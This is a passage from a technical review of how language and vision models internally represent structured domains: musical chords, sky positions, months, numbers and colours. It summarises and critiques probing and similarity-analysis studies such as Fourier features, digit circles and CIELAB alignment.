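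Their second example is the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. One symmetry shifts every chord by the same interval, and the other flips the chords, exchanging major with minor. A table that obeyed both symmetries exactly, with only 19 free values, explained 82% of the variation in the real table from 371 Bach chorales. The vectors formed two interleaved circles in the order of the circle of fifths. The same circles appeared inside ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91 between predicted and actual positions. Storan and colleagues estimated the free values for that comparison from ChordBERT's own vectors, so the result confirms the shape but doesn't show that it came from the statistics of the music.

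The third example is the night sky. Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models prompted about closeness in the sky place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, the coordinates should be spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. The three harmonics that vary most slowly give the sphere itself, and the theory predicts that five faster-varying ones come next, followed by seven that vary faster still.

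Storan and colleagues found this order in five of the seven models they examined. In Mistral Large 2, the four largest directions contained the sphere and a direction that separates stars from constellations. After a rotation, positions on the sphere matched the real sky with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. The next set of harmonics matched at 0.73, compared with 0.17 when shuffled. This second match is the better test because the sphere was already known.

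These harmonics would appear in any model whose similarities fall with angle, whatever the reason, so the link to text needs separate evidence. The researchers looked for it in 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between objects. Word vectors from those four matched the true sphere at 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. This selection favours the result, because the inner product of two points on a unit sphere is the cosine of the angle between them. The faster harmonics depend less directly on the selection, and their match was only 0.39, against 0.27 for shuffled objects.

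In the Wikipedia sample, the correlation between co-occurrence and position was 0.01, mostly because the names usually refer to something else. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like the four guides would produce a sphere as clear as the model's. A large language model's training data could well include that much, but it presumably also includes star catalogues that give coordinates, and we can't tell from the theory which source matters more.

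### Context and calculation

The theory describes static word vectors and leaves out context. In Gemma 2, the representation of "May" moves into its place on the circle over successive layers, provided the prompt makes clear that it means the month. Karkada and colleagues say their theory can't explain this.

The theory also doesn't explain how later layers use the ring. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates the month six months after August by adding six and eight to get fourteen, using the same base-10 mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converting fourteen to February. It does not rotate half a turn around the ring, as one might guess.

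They showed this by copying the part of the vector that holds the result from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying the other way, from the August question into a sum, made the model output 14 (or sometimes 114). The model does the addition in layer 18 at the last token, using 28 neurons that respond to periodic features of numbers. A ring for the answer becomes reliably detectable at that position only in layers 22 to 25. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model often failed when converting the sum back to a month.

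This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day's vector before the addition. The model can use the ring to represent the input day and do the addition some other way.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a closer connection between shape and output in the same model. It fits one curve through the vectors for days or months and another through the model's answer probabilities, and finds that distances along the two roughly match. This result may depend on the layer. Gupta and colleagues found that moving around the weekday ring changed the output smoothly at layer 28, near the end of the network, but in steps at layer 2. Late vectors already encode the probabilities of the next word, so a match there is less surprising and doesn't show that the early ring has the same role.

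## Do different models represent numbers in the same way?

The months form a ring because one slow wave, with a single cycle a year, dominates their vectors. Numbers in language models have fast waves as well. Many models have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, and so one input embedding $e(n)$ for each. To look for repeating patterns, researchers put these embeddings in numerical order and apply a discrete Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods:

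$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\,\exp(-2\pi i\nu n)$$

Here $N$ is 1,000 and $\nu$ is the frequency, so the wave repeats every $1/\nu$ numbers. The squared length of $F_\nu$ is the power at that frequency. An entry that is high for even numbers and low for odd ones adds power at period 2. Anything that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can add power at period 10 and at 10 divided by a whole number, such as 5, 2.5 and 2.

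In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found peaks at these periods in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL and other models.

### Waves, digits and a helix

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. When they filtered the fast waves out of the outputs of all its attention and MLP layers, accuracy fell to 27%. When they filtered out the slow waves instead, it fell to 6%. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers caused errors of less than 6, while removing the slow waves from the MLP layers caused errors of 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit correct. The slow waves therefore give the approximate size of the answer, and the fast waves determine the exact number.

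Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for a separate circle for each digit of a number. Their probe maps a number's vector to a point on a circle with the ten possible digits spaced evenly around it. Combining the probes for all the digits recovered the whole number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases recovered it less than 20% of the time. Llama has one token for each number up to 999 and Mistral has one for each digit, so the agreement doesn't depend on the models splitting numbers into tokens the same way.

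They also moved Llama's vector to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should, for example, turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, although about half its answers were close. It evidently uses the circles, but it probably has other copies of the information too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves with a straight line. They modelled the vector for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix multiplied by

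$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

With one period, this is a helix, a spiral that climbs as it turns. They fitted it to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test it in GPT-J, they ran the model on a sum and replaced the first number's vector with the helix's approximation of the vector for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the model's actual vector for that number and 3.09 for using a polynomial curve with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

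The helix did less well on other tasks. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, inserting the main directions of variation worked better than inserting the helix, so the vectors contain something the helix leaves out. The period of 100 was also partly a choice, which Kantamneni and Tegmark made because our number system is decimal.

### Comparing model families directly

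Models can have similar waves but different distances between numbers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used RSA to compare these distances in the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. As a baseline, they computed the same score for 1,000 random word pieces that all the models share. Every pair of models agreed more on numbers than on word pieces, though the Phi models matched the others less well.

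This is direct evidence of shared shape, which the research on maps mostly lacks. But random word pieces are a weak baseline because they have no order. Two models that only arranged numbers roughly by size, or by how often they occur in text, would also score above this baseline. Subtracting the similarity due to size, number of digits and frequency would show whether the models share anything more specific.

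Štefánik and colleagues also ranked the frequencies in each of the eight models by strength, and the same 63 were at the top in every model. They chose 63 because it was the longest list on which the models agreed perfectly, so the perfect agreement is partly a result of that choice. Even so, eight models would be very unlikely to share the same top 63 out of about 500 distinct frequencies by chance.

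At least one model is an exception. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B has little of the usual wave pattern in its input embeddings, yet gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. The later study excluded models above 30 billion parameters, which would rule this one out.

Where the pattern does exist, it helps researchers choose a probe. Kadlčík and colleagues gave every integer a fixed list of sines and cosines. Their probe learns one linear map for the embeddings and another for these lists, then picks the integer whose list best matches the embedding. It can therefore identify numbers that were missing from its training data. It did so almost perfectly in most models, and its accuracy on shuffled embeddings was zero. Plain linear regression was much less accurate, so earlier researchers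 had underestimated how precisely the embeddings specify a number.

Imprecise embeddings account for some arithmetic errors, but the share varies widely between models. In OLMo 2 13B, 41% of wrong additions involved a number that the probe misread. In Llama 3 8B, 8% of wrong additions and none of the wrong subtractions did. When the researchers adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers misread in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999) to fit the pattern, the error rate for additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

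Štefánik and colleagues later corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors by pushing activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. They supplied that answer themselves, so the result shows that the model can use the pattern but doesn't show that imprecise waves caused the errors.

### A peak doesn't mean that the digit is readable

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks in a much wider range of systems, including GloVe, fastText, transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and newer recurrent models such as Mamba, which update a running memory as they read instead of looking back over the text with attention. A plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text also has the peaks, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours.

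Such a count can't distinguish 43 from 47 reliably, so the peaks alone say little about what a model has learned. Fu and colleagues therefore also fitted a linear probe to predict $n \bmod T$, the remainder after dividing $n$ by $T$. For $T=10$ this is the last digit. They scored it on held-out numbers with Cohen's kappa, which sets chance to 0 and perfect accuracy to 100%:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

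They trained several models of similar overall size on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. For the last digit, a transformer scored 85, or about 87% accuracy. Gated DeltaNet, one of the newer recurrent designs, scored 78. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, scored about 0, even though it had more power at period 10 than the transformer. The raw counts also scored about 0.

Fu and colleagues call the shared peaks *spectral convergence* and the remainders that a probe can read *geometric convergence*. The second name could mislead, because a probe can read the same information from models that arrange it in different shapes.

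Their theorem explains how the peaks and the probe can disagree. If there is no power at period $T$ or its fractions, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, and the probe has no difference in averages to use. Power at those periods is therefore necessary. (This holds for the logistic regression they fit, but not for every possible linear boundary. Suppose four even numbers sit at −3, 1, 1 and 1 and four odd numbers at 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are zero, yet a cut at zero sorts six of the eight correctly.)

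To show that power isn't sufficient, they construct an embedding with a single dimension,

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m$$

where $r$ is the last digit of $n$ and $m$ is the number without its last digit. For 47, $r=7$ and $m=4$. With $A=5$, and $n$ running from 0 to 999, two choices of $B$ give very different results:

| | $B = 0.03$ | $B = 31$ |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers ending in 3 lie between | 15 and 17.97 | 15 and 3,084 |
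| Numbers ending in 4 lie between | 20 and 22.97 | 20 and 3,089 |
| Variance between the digits' averages | 206 | 206 |
| Variance within each digit's group | 0.75 | 800,753 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | about 11% |

A linear classifier can cut a line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit. Each digit has its own stretch when $B$ is small, but when $B$ is 31, numbers with different last digits alternate along the whole line, so any long stretch contains all ten digits about equally. The total power at period 10 and its fractions is 206,250 in both cases, because it equals $N$ times the variance between the ten digits' averages, and $B$ shifts all of those averages equally.

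Unlike the trained LSTM, the construction need not have clear peaks. The theorem concerns absolute power, but a peak is visible only if it stands out from nearby frequencies, whose power grows with $B$. The peak's height relative to its neighbours is $10A/B$, which is 1,667 in the left column but only 1.6 in the right. The proof requires $B$ to exceed 45, and at $B=50$ the formula reduces to $e(n)=5n$, an ordinary number line with no visible peak. The trained LSTM is therefore better evidence for the point than the theorem.

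The LSTM has a similar problem. Its embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others within each digit's group, and this variation hides the differences between digits. But its embeddings have 1,024 dimensions for only 1,000 numbers, so a probe can easily overfit. A score near zero therefore means that a probe can't easily learn to read the last digit from a few hundred examples, though the embeddings may still encode it.

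### Which parts of the text matter

To find out where readable digits come from, Fu and colleagues retrained the same transformer while removing different kinds of information from its training. The peaks survived in every case, but the probe's scores did not:

| Change to training | What it removes | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | some contact between numbers | 77.2 |
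| At most 2 numbers | most contact | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number | all contact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | distant context | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | all but close context | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | more of the close context | 47.4 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | all but one neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a sequence from other documents | the link between numbers and the words around them | 28.8 |
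| Each number redrawn at random | everything except overall frequency | about 0 |

In the last row, frequencies alone produce the peaks. Swapping preserves realistic sequences of numbers but breaks their connection to the text, and it lowers the score by 57 points. Keeping numbers apart preserves their connection to nearby text but still lowers the score by 40 points. A model therefore learns the last digit both from the words around a number and from other numbers. The size of the effect of other numbers is uncertain, because the researchers separated the numbers by dividing the text into shorter segments, which also removed distant words.

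Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the first and last of these models on addition with six and nine digits. The model trained on unaltered text learned much faster. This fits the idea that readable digits are useful, but the other model had also never seen a number in a meaningful context, which may have slowed its learning too.

### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues also varied the architecture and the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. They compared AdamW, a standard choice, with the newer Muon. These are the scores for the last digit:

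| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not given | about 0 |

With AdamW alone, the transformer loses its lead and Mamba-2 does best, so neither optimizer is better for every architecture. Difficulty in training deep stacks of layers seems to explain the LSTM's failure better than an inability to represent digits. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised its score to 39. Recurrence itself isn't the cause, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent.

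Eight published models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, all scored above 99 for the last digit. The models agree much less on remainders that decimal notation doesn't show. For division by 3, Llama-3-8B scored 99.8 and Falcon-Mamba-7B scored 48.5. For division by 7, seven of the eight were near chance, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4. The structure these models reliably share is therefore closely tied to how people write numbers.

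### Tokens and number bases

Ordinary text contains many clues about digits, so Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When operands had up to nine digits, each number took up to three tokens of three digits, and both optimizers produced the peaks and nearly perfect scores for division by 2, 5 and 10. When every operand and sum fit into one token, the waves varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights, and the scores stayed near chance.

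Their explanation is that long addition forces the model to work with remainders. To add 123,456 and 654,789, the model has to add 456 and 789, output 245 and carry 1. Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000:

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000$$

Periods that divide 1,000, such as 2, 5 and 10, are useful for this. Sums below 1,000 never wrap round, so single-token addition doesn't favour any period. This also fits an earlier result. Zhou and colleagues found no peaks in GPT-2-XL after training it from scratch on single-token addition. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs that started with frozen embeddings from a model trained on ordinary text.

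A further experiment kept the task fixed at six-digit addition and changed only the tokens. The model with three-digit tokens learned the peaks and the remainders, while the model with one token for most numbers learned neither. But the second model needs up to a million number tokens, and each appears much less often in training, which could partly explain the difference.

Finally, Fu and colleagues changed the base. Six-digit addition in base 10 made remainders for 2, 5 and 10 readable, and base 15 did the same for 3, 5 and 15, so the periods depend on the base. Base 16 produced only arbitrary peaks and scores no better than chance. They attribute this to 10 and 15 each splitting into two factors with no common divisor above 1, which lets a model solve two smaller problems and combine the results, while 16 is a power of 2. This explanation seems incomplete, because in base 16, as in any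 even base, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether its two operands are odd or even, so the model could still have used period 2.

### Number lines

The fast waves distinguish nearby numbers but don't show which of two distant numbers is larger. A model needs something like a number line for that, and researchers disagree about how the numbers on it are spaced. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) projected the hidden vectors of language models onto one dimension and found that larger numbers were closer together, much as on a logarithmic scale. It compared this with the hypothesis that people have a logarithmic mental number line. Other researchers had fitted linear probes and found that a number's value was easier to predict than its logarithm.

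*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both findings can be right. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges, so a linear probe can succeed even if the overall layout is compressed. The probe may lose little accuracy over longer ranges too. For numbers spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, a linear fit on the logarithm alone predicts the number itself with an R² of about 0.75, and a probe can use other directions to correct the remaining error.

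The same paper doesn't test for periodic patterns, because that test was planned only if the linear, logarithmic and power-law models fitted poorly, with an R² below 0.20, and all the values were above 0.68. These high values aren't evidence against the waves, because a smooth curve can explain most of the variation in distances while the last digit accounts for part of the remainder. A measure such as RSA also gives most weight to the large differences.

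The number line may also be uneven. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, a number's position along the main direction of variation rises almost steadily from 0 to 99 but jumps at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* cites a finding that models mix numerical distance with similarity in spelling. The numbers 199 and 200, for example, are adjacent in value but spelled very differently.

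### Counting objects in pictures

The problem is different for image networks, because a picture of seven apples contains no numeral. Researchers call the number of objects in a picture its *numerosity*. According to *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Stoianov and Zorzi were the first to report a number sense in a neural network, and Nasr and colleagues later studied numerosity in a network trained only to recognise objects.

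A network can respond to numerosity without being able to compare quantities in general. In *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023) trained several kinds of network to judge whether a quantity was nearer to a small or a large reference number, a task psychologists give to animals and infants. Networks designed for vision did best, and their judgements often resembled those of people and animals. But even the best networks failed when the test pictures differed from those used in training.

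Some of the apparent number sense in image networks doesn't come from learning. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) reports that individual units respond selectively to particular numerosities even in untrained networks, which compare quantities about as well as trained ones in basic tests. Finding number-selective units in two image networks is therefore weak evidence that both learned about number from the world. Training on photographs did change the geometry, by increasing the angle between the directions for numerosity and proportion, so that a readout worked better when the two conflicted. Training without category labels and training on synthetic images had similar effects.

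Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between the number geometry of a vision network and that of a separately trained language model. The nearest result comes from a single multimodal model, which handles both images and text. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) took the directions that control a numerical result in one modality and used them to change the result in another. Reusing the directions unchanged recovered 53.2% of the effect, while rotating and rescaling them first recovered 91.4%. This is good evidence that number representations have a shared shape across modalities and that the model uses it. But all parts of that model trained together and produce answers from the same vocabulary of digits, which favours a shared shape in a way that wouldn't apply to two separate models.

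If someone compares the two kinds of model, they are more likely to find a shared representation of magnitude than shared decimal waves. Pictures of dots contain nothing that repeats every ten objects, so there is no obvious reason for a vision network trained on them to develop the waves.

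## Do models trained only on text recover the structure of colour?

A model trained only on text receives numbers directly as digits, but it has no visual experience of colour. If its vectors for colour words are arranged the way people see colours, the arrangement must come from how people write about colour. This makes colour a sharper test than maps or dates, because writers often state where a city is or when something happened, but rarely how similar purple looks to blue.

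Most researchers take CIELAB as their standard for how colours look. The International Commission on Illumination designed this colour space so that distance roughly matches perceived difference. Each colour has a lightness $L^*$, a position between green and red $a^*$, and a position between blue and yellow $b^*$. The simplest measure of the difference between two colours is

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

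and later formulas correct it where it fits perception badly.

### Eighteen colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic comparison between CIELAB and the vectors of language models. They used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. They kept the 18 most common names and placed each at the average CIELAB position of the chips given that name.

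The models were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The researchers put each colour word into 366 sentences of a few fixed forms, such as "the red skirt is there", and averaged the word's vectors. They then compared the models with CIELAB using RSA with Kendall's τ. For two randomly chosen pairs of colours, τ is the probability that the same pair is more alike in both the model and CIELAB, minus the probability that the order is reversed. The baselines were fastText and counts of the words that occur near each colour word.

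| Vectors | τ with CIELAB | Linear map to CIELAB |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (three window sizes) | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |

A τ of 0.24 means agreement on about 62% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from a copy of CIELAB. Abdou and colleagues conclude that language models encode the structure markedly better than simple counts do. They hardly improve on fastText, though, and the transformers had many layers from which to pick the best score. Averaged over layers, BERT scored 0.19 and ELECTRA 0.16, both below fastText. (RoBERTa reached 0.33 at one layer for words without a sentence, but scores for isolated words averaged near zero across layers.)

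The linear map looks more impressive than it is. The researchers gave each chip $c$ the average of the vectors for its names, weighted by how many people used each name:

$$x_c = \sum_w p(w \mid c)\, e_w$$

A regression then predicts the chips' CIELAB coordinates from these averages. The score is the share of variance it explains, minus the share it explains when the coordinates are shuffled among the chips. Unlike RSA, this score could be high even if the word vectors held no information about colour, because the naming proportions $p(w \mid c)$ already contain a lot of it. If 30 people call a chip "purple" and 21 call it "violet", its vector lies between the vectors for those two words, wherever they are in the model. As long as the 18 word vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can recover the proportions. Eighteen random vectors would therefore probably score about as well. Subtracting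 the shuffled score doesn't correct for this, because shuffling also breaks the link between names and colours. This would explain why every method scores between 0.70 and 0.78.

Abdou and colleagues also tested four smaller BERT models. The best layer's τ rose from 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.16 in the largest, though the second smallest did slightly better than the third smallest. Having more layers to choose from could raise a larger model's best score, but the average over layers also rose with size. The trend is plausible, but 18 colour words are too few to establish it.

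Warm colours such as yellow, orange and red matched CIELAB better on average than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this to a finding by Gibson and colleagues (2017) that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because important objects are more often warm-coloured than backgrounds are. A simpler explanation for the linear map result is that people use "blue" and "green" for a wide range of chips, so many of those chips have nearly identical vectors and the regression can't separate them. Warm colours also had higher RSA scores, which this doesn't explain. Usage in text seems to matter too, since words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched less well.

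*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) lists Patel and Pavlick's 2022 work among later studies with similar results. That work was on mapping colour and direction terms from a few examples.

### Asking models to rate colours

A model's answers about colour don't directly show the geometry of its activations, because it could work out an answer without storing colours in any particular arrangement. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs from a set of 14 colours. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, and the other two models' ratings at above 0.6. When the researchers used GPT-4's ratings of a larger set to place similar colours close together on a plane, the colours formed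 the familiar colour wheel.

The prompts gave each colour as a hex code. The code #FF0000, for example, means full red and no green or blue, so the prompt contains the colour's coordinates. The human ratings also came from an older published study, which may have been in the models' training data.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used 93 colours, again as hex codes, and compared the models with 426 people with typical colour vision. They also checked how well plain distances in CIELAB and RGB (the red, green and blue values in the code) predicted people's ratings. Besides rank correlation, they used a method that isn't told which colour is which. It looks for the pairing $\Gamma$ that minimises

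$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\, \Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is how different people find colours $i$ and $j$, $D'_{kl}$ is the model's rating for colours $k$ and $l$, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight with which the method pairs colour $i$ with colour $k$. The researchers then counted how many colours the method had paired with themselves.

| Compared with people | Rank correlation | Colours matched, of 93 |
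|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |

About one match would occur by chance. The matching score counts only exact matches, so it exaggerates differences. A pairing that moved every colour one step round the colour wheel would score zero. GPT-3.5's errors, unlike CIELAB's, were mostly between similar colours.

GPT-4's training included images. Marjieh and colleagues doubt that the images mattered, because GPT-4 improved on the older models by about as much for musical pitch as for colour. But GPT-3.5, the text-only model in the table, has a correlation hardly better than that of RGB, which is easy to compute from the codes. Ratings are therefore weak evidence that text alone teaches a model how similar colours look. Kawakita and colleagues also could not examine GPT-4's internal vectors.

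Marjieh and colleagues also asked the models to name the 330 chips, again from hex codes. When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 separated *siniy* (dark blue) from *goluboy* (light blue), as Russian speakers do. The codes were the same in English and Russian, so GPT-4's grouping of colours depends partly on the language of the prompt.

### Ten languages, layer by layer

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined the activations of newer models. They used 8,521 colour descriptions in Chinese, English, French, German, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. They also used a second collection, in six languages, with more fanciful names such as "garden's darkest night". At every layer, they averaged each description's vectors over its tokens and used CKA to compare the averages with CIELAB.

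The first three columns of figures below are averages over five samples of 122 English descriptions. Layer 0 is the input embeddings. The last two columns compare English descriptions that contain a *basic colour term* with those that don't. Basic colour terms are the short, common words that nearly all speakers share, and English has eleven, including "red", "brown" and "grey".

| Model | Best layer | CKA at best layer | CKA at last layer | Best CKA, with basic term | Best CKA, without |
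|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 (varies) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

(The last two figures for Gemma 2 2B come from only 27 descriptions each.)

Loyola and colleagues describe a "perceptual window" in the early to middle layers, followed by a decline, but most of the peaks in this table are at the input embeddings (layer 0) or the layer after them. A peak at layer 0 does not come from the model's processing of context, because the average of a description's input embeddings depends only on which tokens the description contains.

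Loyola and colleagues report a three- to fourfold advantage for descriptions that contain a basic colour term, and suggest that such terms evoke standard colour categories. Shared words could produce much of the same effect. Suppose every word has a random vector of the same length, at right angles to all the others, and each description is represented by the average of its word vectors. "Light green" shares one word with "dark green" and one with "light blue", but none with "dark blue". The four descriptions therefore form a square, with lightness along one side and hue along the other. In CIELAB, the four colours form roughly a rectangle with its corners in the same order. If the difference in hue is twice the difference in lightness, the linear CKA between the square and the rectangle is 0.86, although the word vectors contain no information about colour. Names like "shark skin" share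 few words with other names, so they would gain little from this effect.

The paper's shuffled and random baselines scored near zero. A harder baseline would give each word its own random vector, which would show how much of the alignment comes from the wording alone.

### Shared across languages, but not perceptual?

Loyola and colleagues also compared languages within each model, using descriptions of the same colours. The average CKA between languages ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across models at the input embeddings, but fell to between 0.29 and 0.56 by the last layer. Because these scores are much higher than those with CIELAB, Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a colour geometry that is partly shared between languages but only weakly matches human colour perception.

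The two sets of scores are hard to compare because CKA's chance level depends on the number of dimensions, and CIELAB has only three. For pure noise with 200 items, linear CKA is about 0.94 if both sides have 3,000 dimensions, but about 0.12 if one side has three. Loyola and colleagues used a different kernel, so these figures don't estimate their baselines. The comparison between languages also needs its own shuffled baseline, and its matched sets are small because eight of the ten languages have at most 406 distinct colours each. Wording could also contribute, since many languages describe colours by combining a word for lightness with a word for hue, so even random word vectors could form similar squares in English and Spanish.

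The colour geometry weakens with depth, which complicates claims that models converge. At the layer where each model best matches CIELAB, five models have a little structure in common, and at their last layers they have even less. Agreement at layer 0 is also better evidence about the words people use for colours than about what the models compute from them.

The models may retain information about colour even as CKA declines. Linear probes for whether a colour is warm or cool were most accurate at layer 6 in Mistral (96.7%) and layer 4 in Llama (95.0%), after the CKA in the table had peaked. In the layers with low CKA, a few directions also tended to account for most of the variation. CKA mostly reflects those directions, so a colour layout could survive in the others, like the map in the earlier example of a model with one oversized entry for capitals. Recomputing CKA without those few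 directions would test this. The probes did get worse towards the last layers, though, so some of the information probably becomes harder to read there.

### Colour in image encoders

An image encoder receives colour directly in its pixels, so its task should be much easier. Igali and Shamoi tested eleven encoders with the same basic architecture on pictures of shaded spheres in the 330 chip colours. They used RSA to compare the encoders with a set of 86 overlapping colour categories, which they and several colleagues had earlier fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. They then calculated how much of the correlation remained after controlling for distance in CIELAB.

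| Training of the encoder | Correlation with human categories | After allowing for CIELAB |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in hidden parts of images (MAE) | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| Match different views of an image (DINOv2) | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Classify labelled photographs | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Match images with captions (CLIP and similar) | 0.44 to 0.56 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

In every encoder except the two MAE models, the match got worse towards the output. Like text models, most image encoders therefore start with colour information from their input and then arrange their vectors more by other things. MAE is trained to reproduce the colours of missing patches, which favours keeping colour information. Igali and Shamoi caution that the encoders also differ in training data and other respects, so the training objective may not be the cause of the difference.

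Researchers disagree about which encoders are most like people. According to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) compared 16 networks with people's similarity ratings of 93 colours, and only CLIP models matched the fine structure. The same paper reports that Ehab and colleagues (2026) tested over 50 encoders on how small a colour difference they can detect, and none of the model families matched people well. Naming, similarity and detection are different measures, so an encoder could do well on one and badly on another.

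Training on captions doesn't guarantee human-like associations between words and colours either. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) found that vision-language models chose colours close to people's for words such as "banana" and "pumpkin", but sometimes chose wrong ones, such as green for "wheat". They got broad colour categories roughly right but missed the finer distinctions people agree on.

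Training on images also shows little sign of changing how a model arranges colour words. In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between text-only models and two models that also learned from images or video.

### Do the two kinds of model agree with each other?

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a small study by Huh and colleagues. For text, they took vectors for 20 colour words from RoBERTa and from SimCSE, a contrastive model built on it. For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from small photographs and calculated how much more often each pair of colours occurred together than expected by chance. They turned each set of similarities into a three-dimensional layout, then rotated and rescaled it to fit CIELAB. They avoided a general linear map because it distorts distances and easily overfits so few words.

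The layouts look similar, but Huh and colleagues give no score for the match. The image layout also comes from pixel counts, so it doesn't show what a trained encoder learns. Nearby pixels often belong to the same surface, which is enough to make similar colours occur together. Words for similar colours must end up close together for some other reason, such as describing the same kinds of object.

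Other studies have compared text models and image encoders with CIELAB or with people, but hardly ever with each other. When models match CIELAB as weakly as text models do, those matches tell us little about how similar the models are to each other. Two models that each have a CKA of 0.24 with CIELAB could have any CKA with each other from 0 to 1. For example, one might arrange colours partly by lightness and the other partly by their position between green and red, and the two arrangements could have nothing in common.

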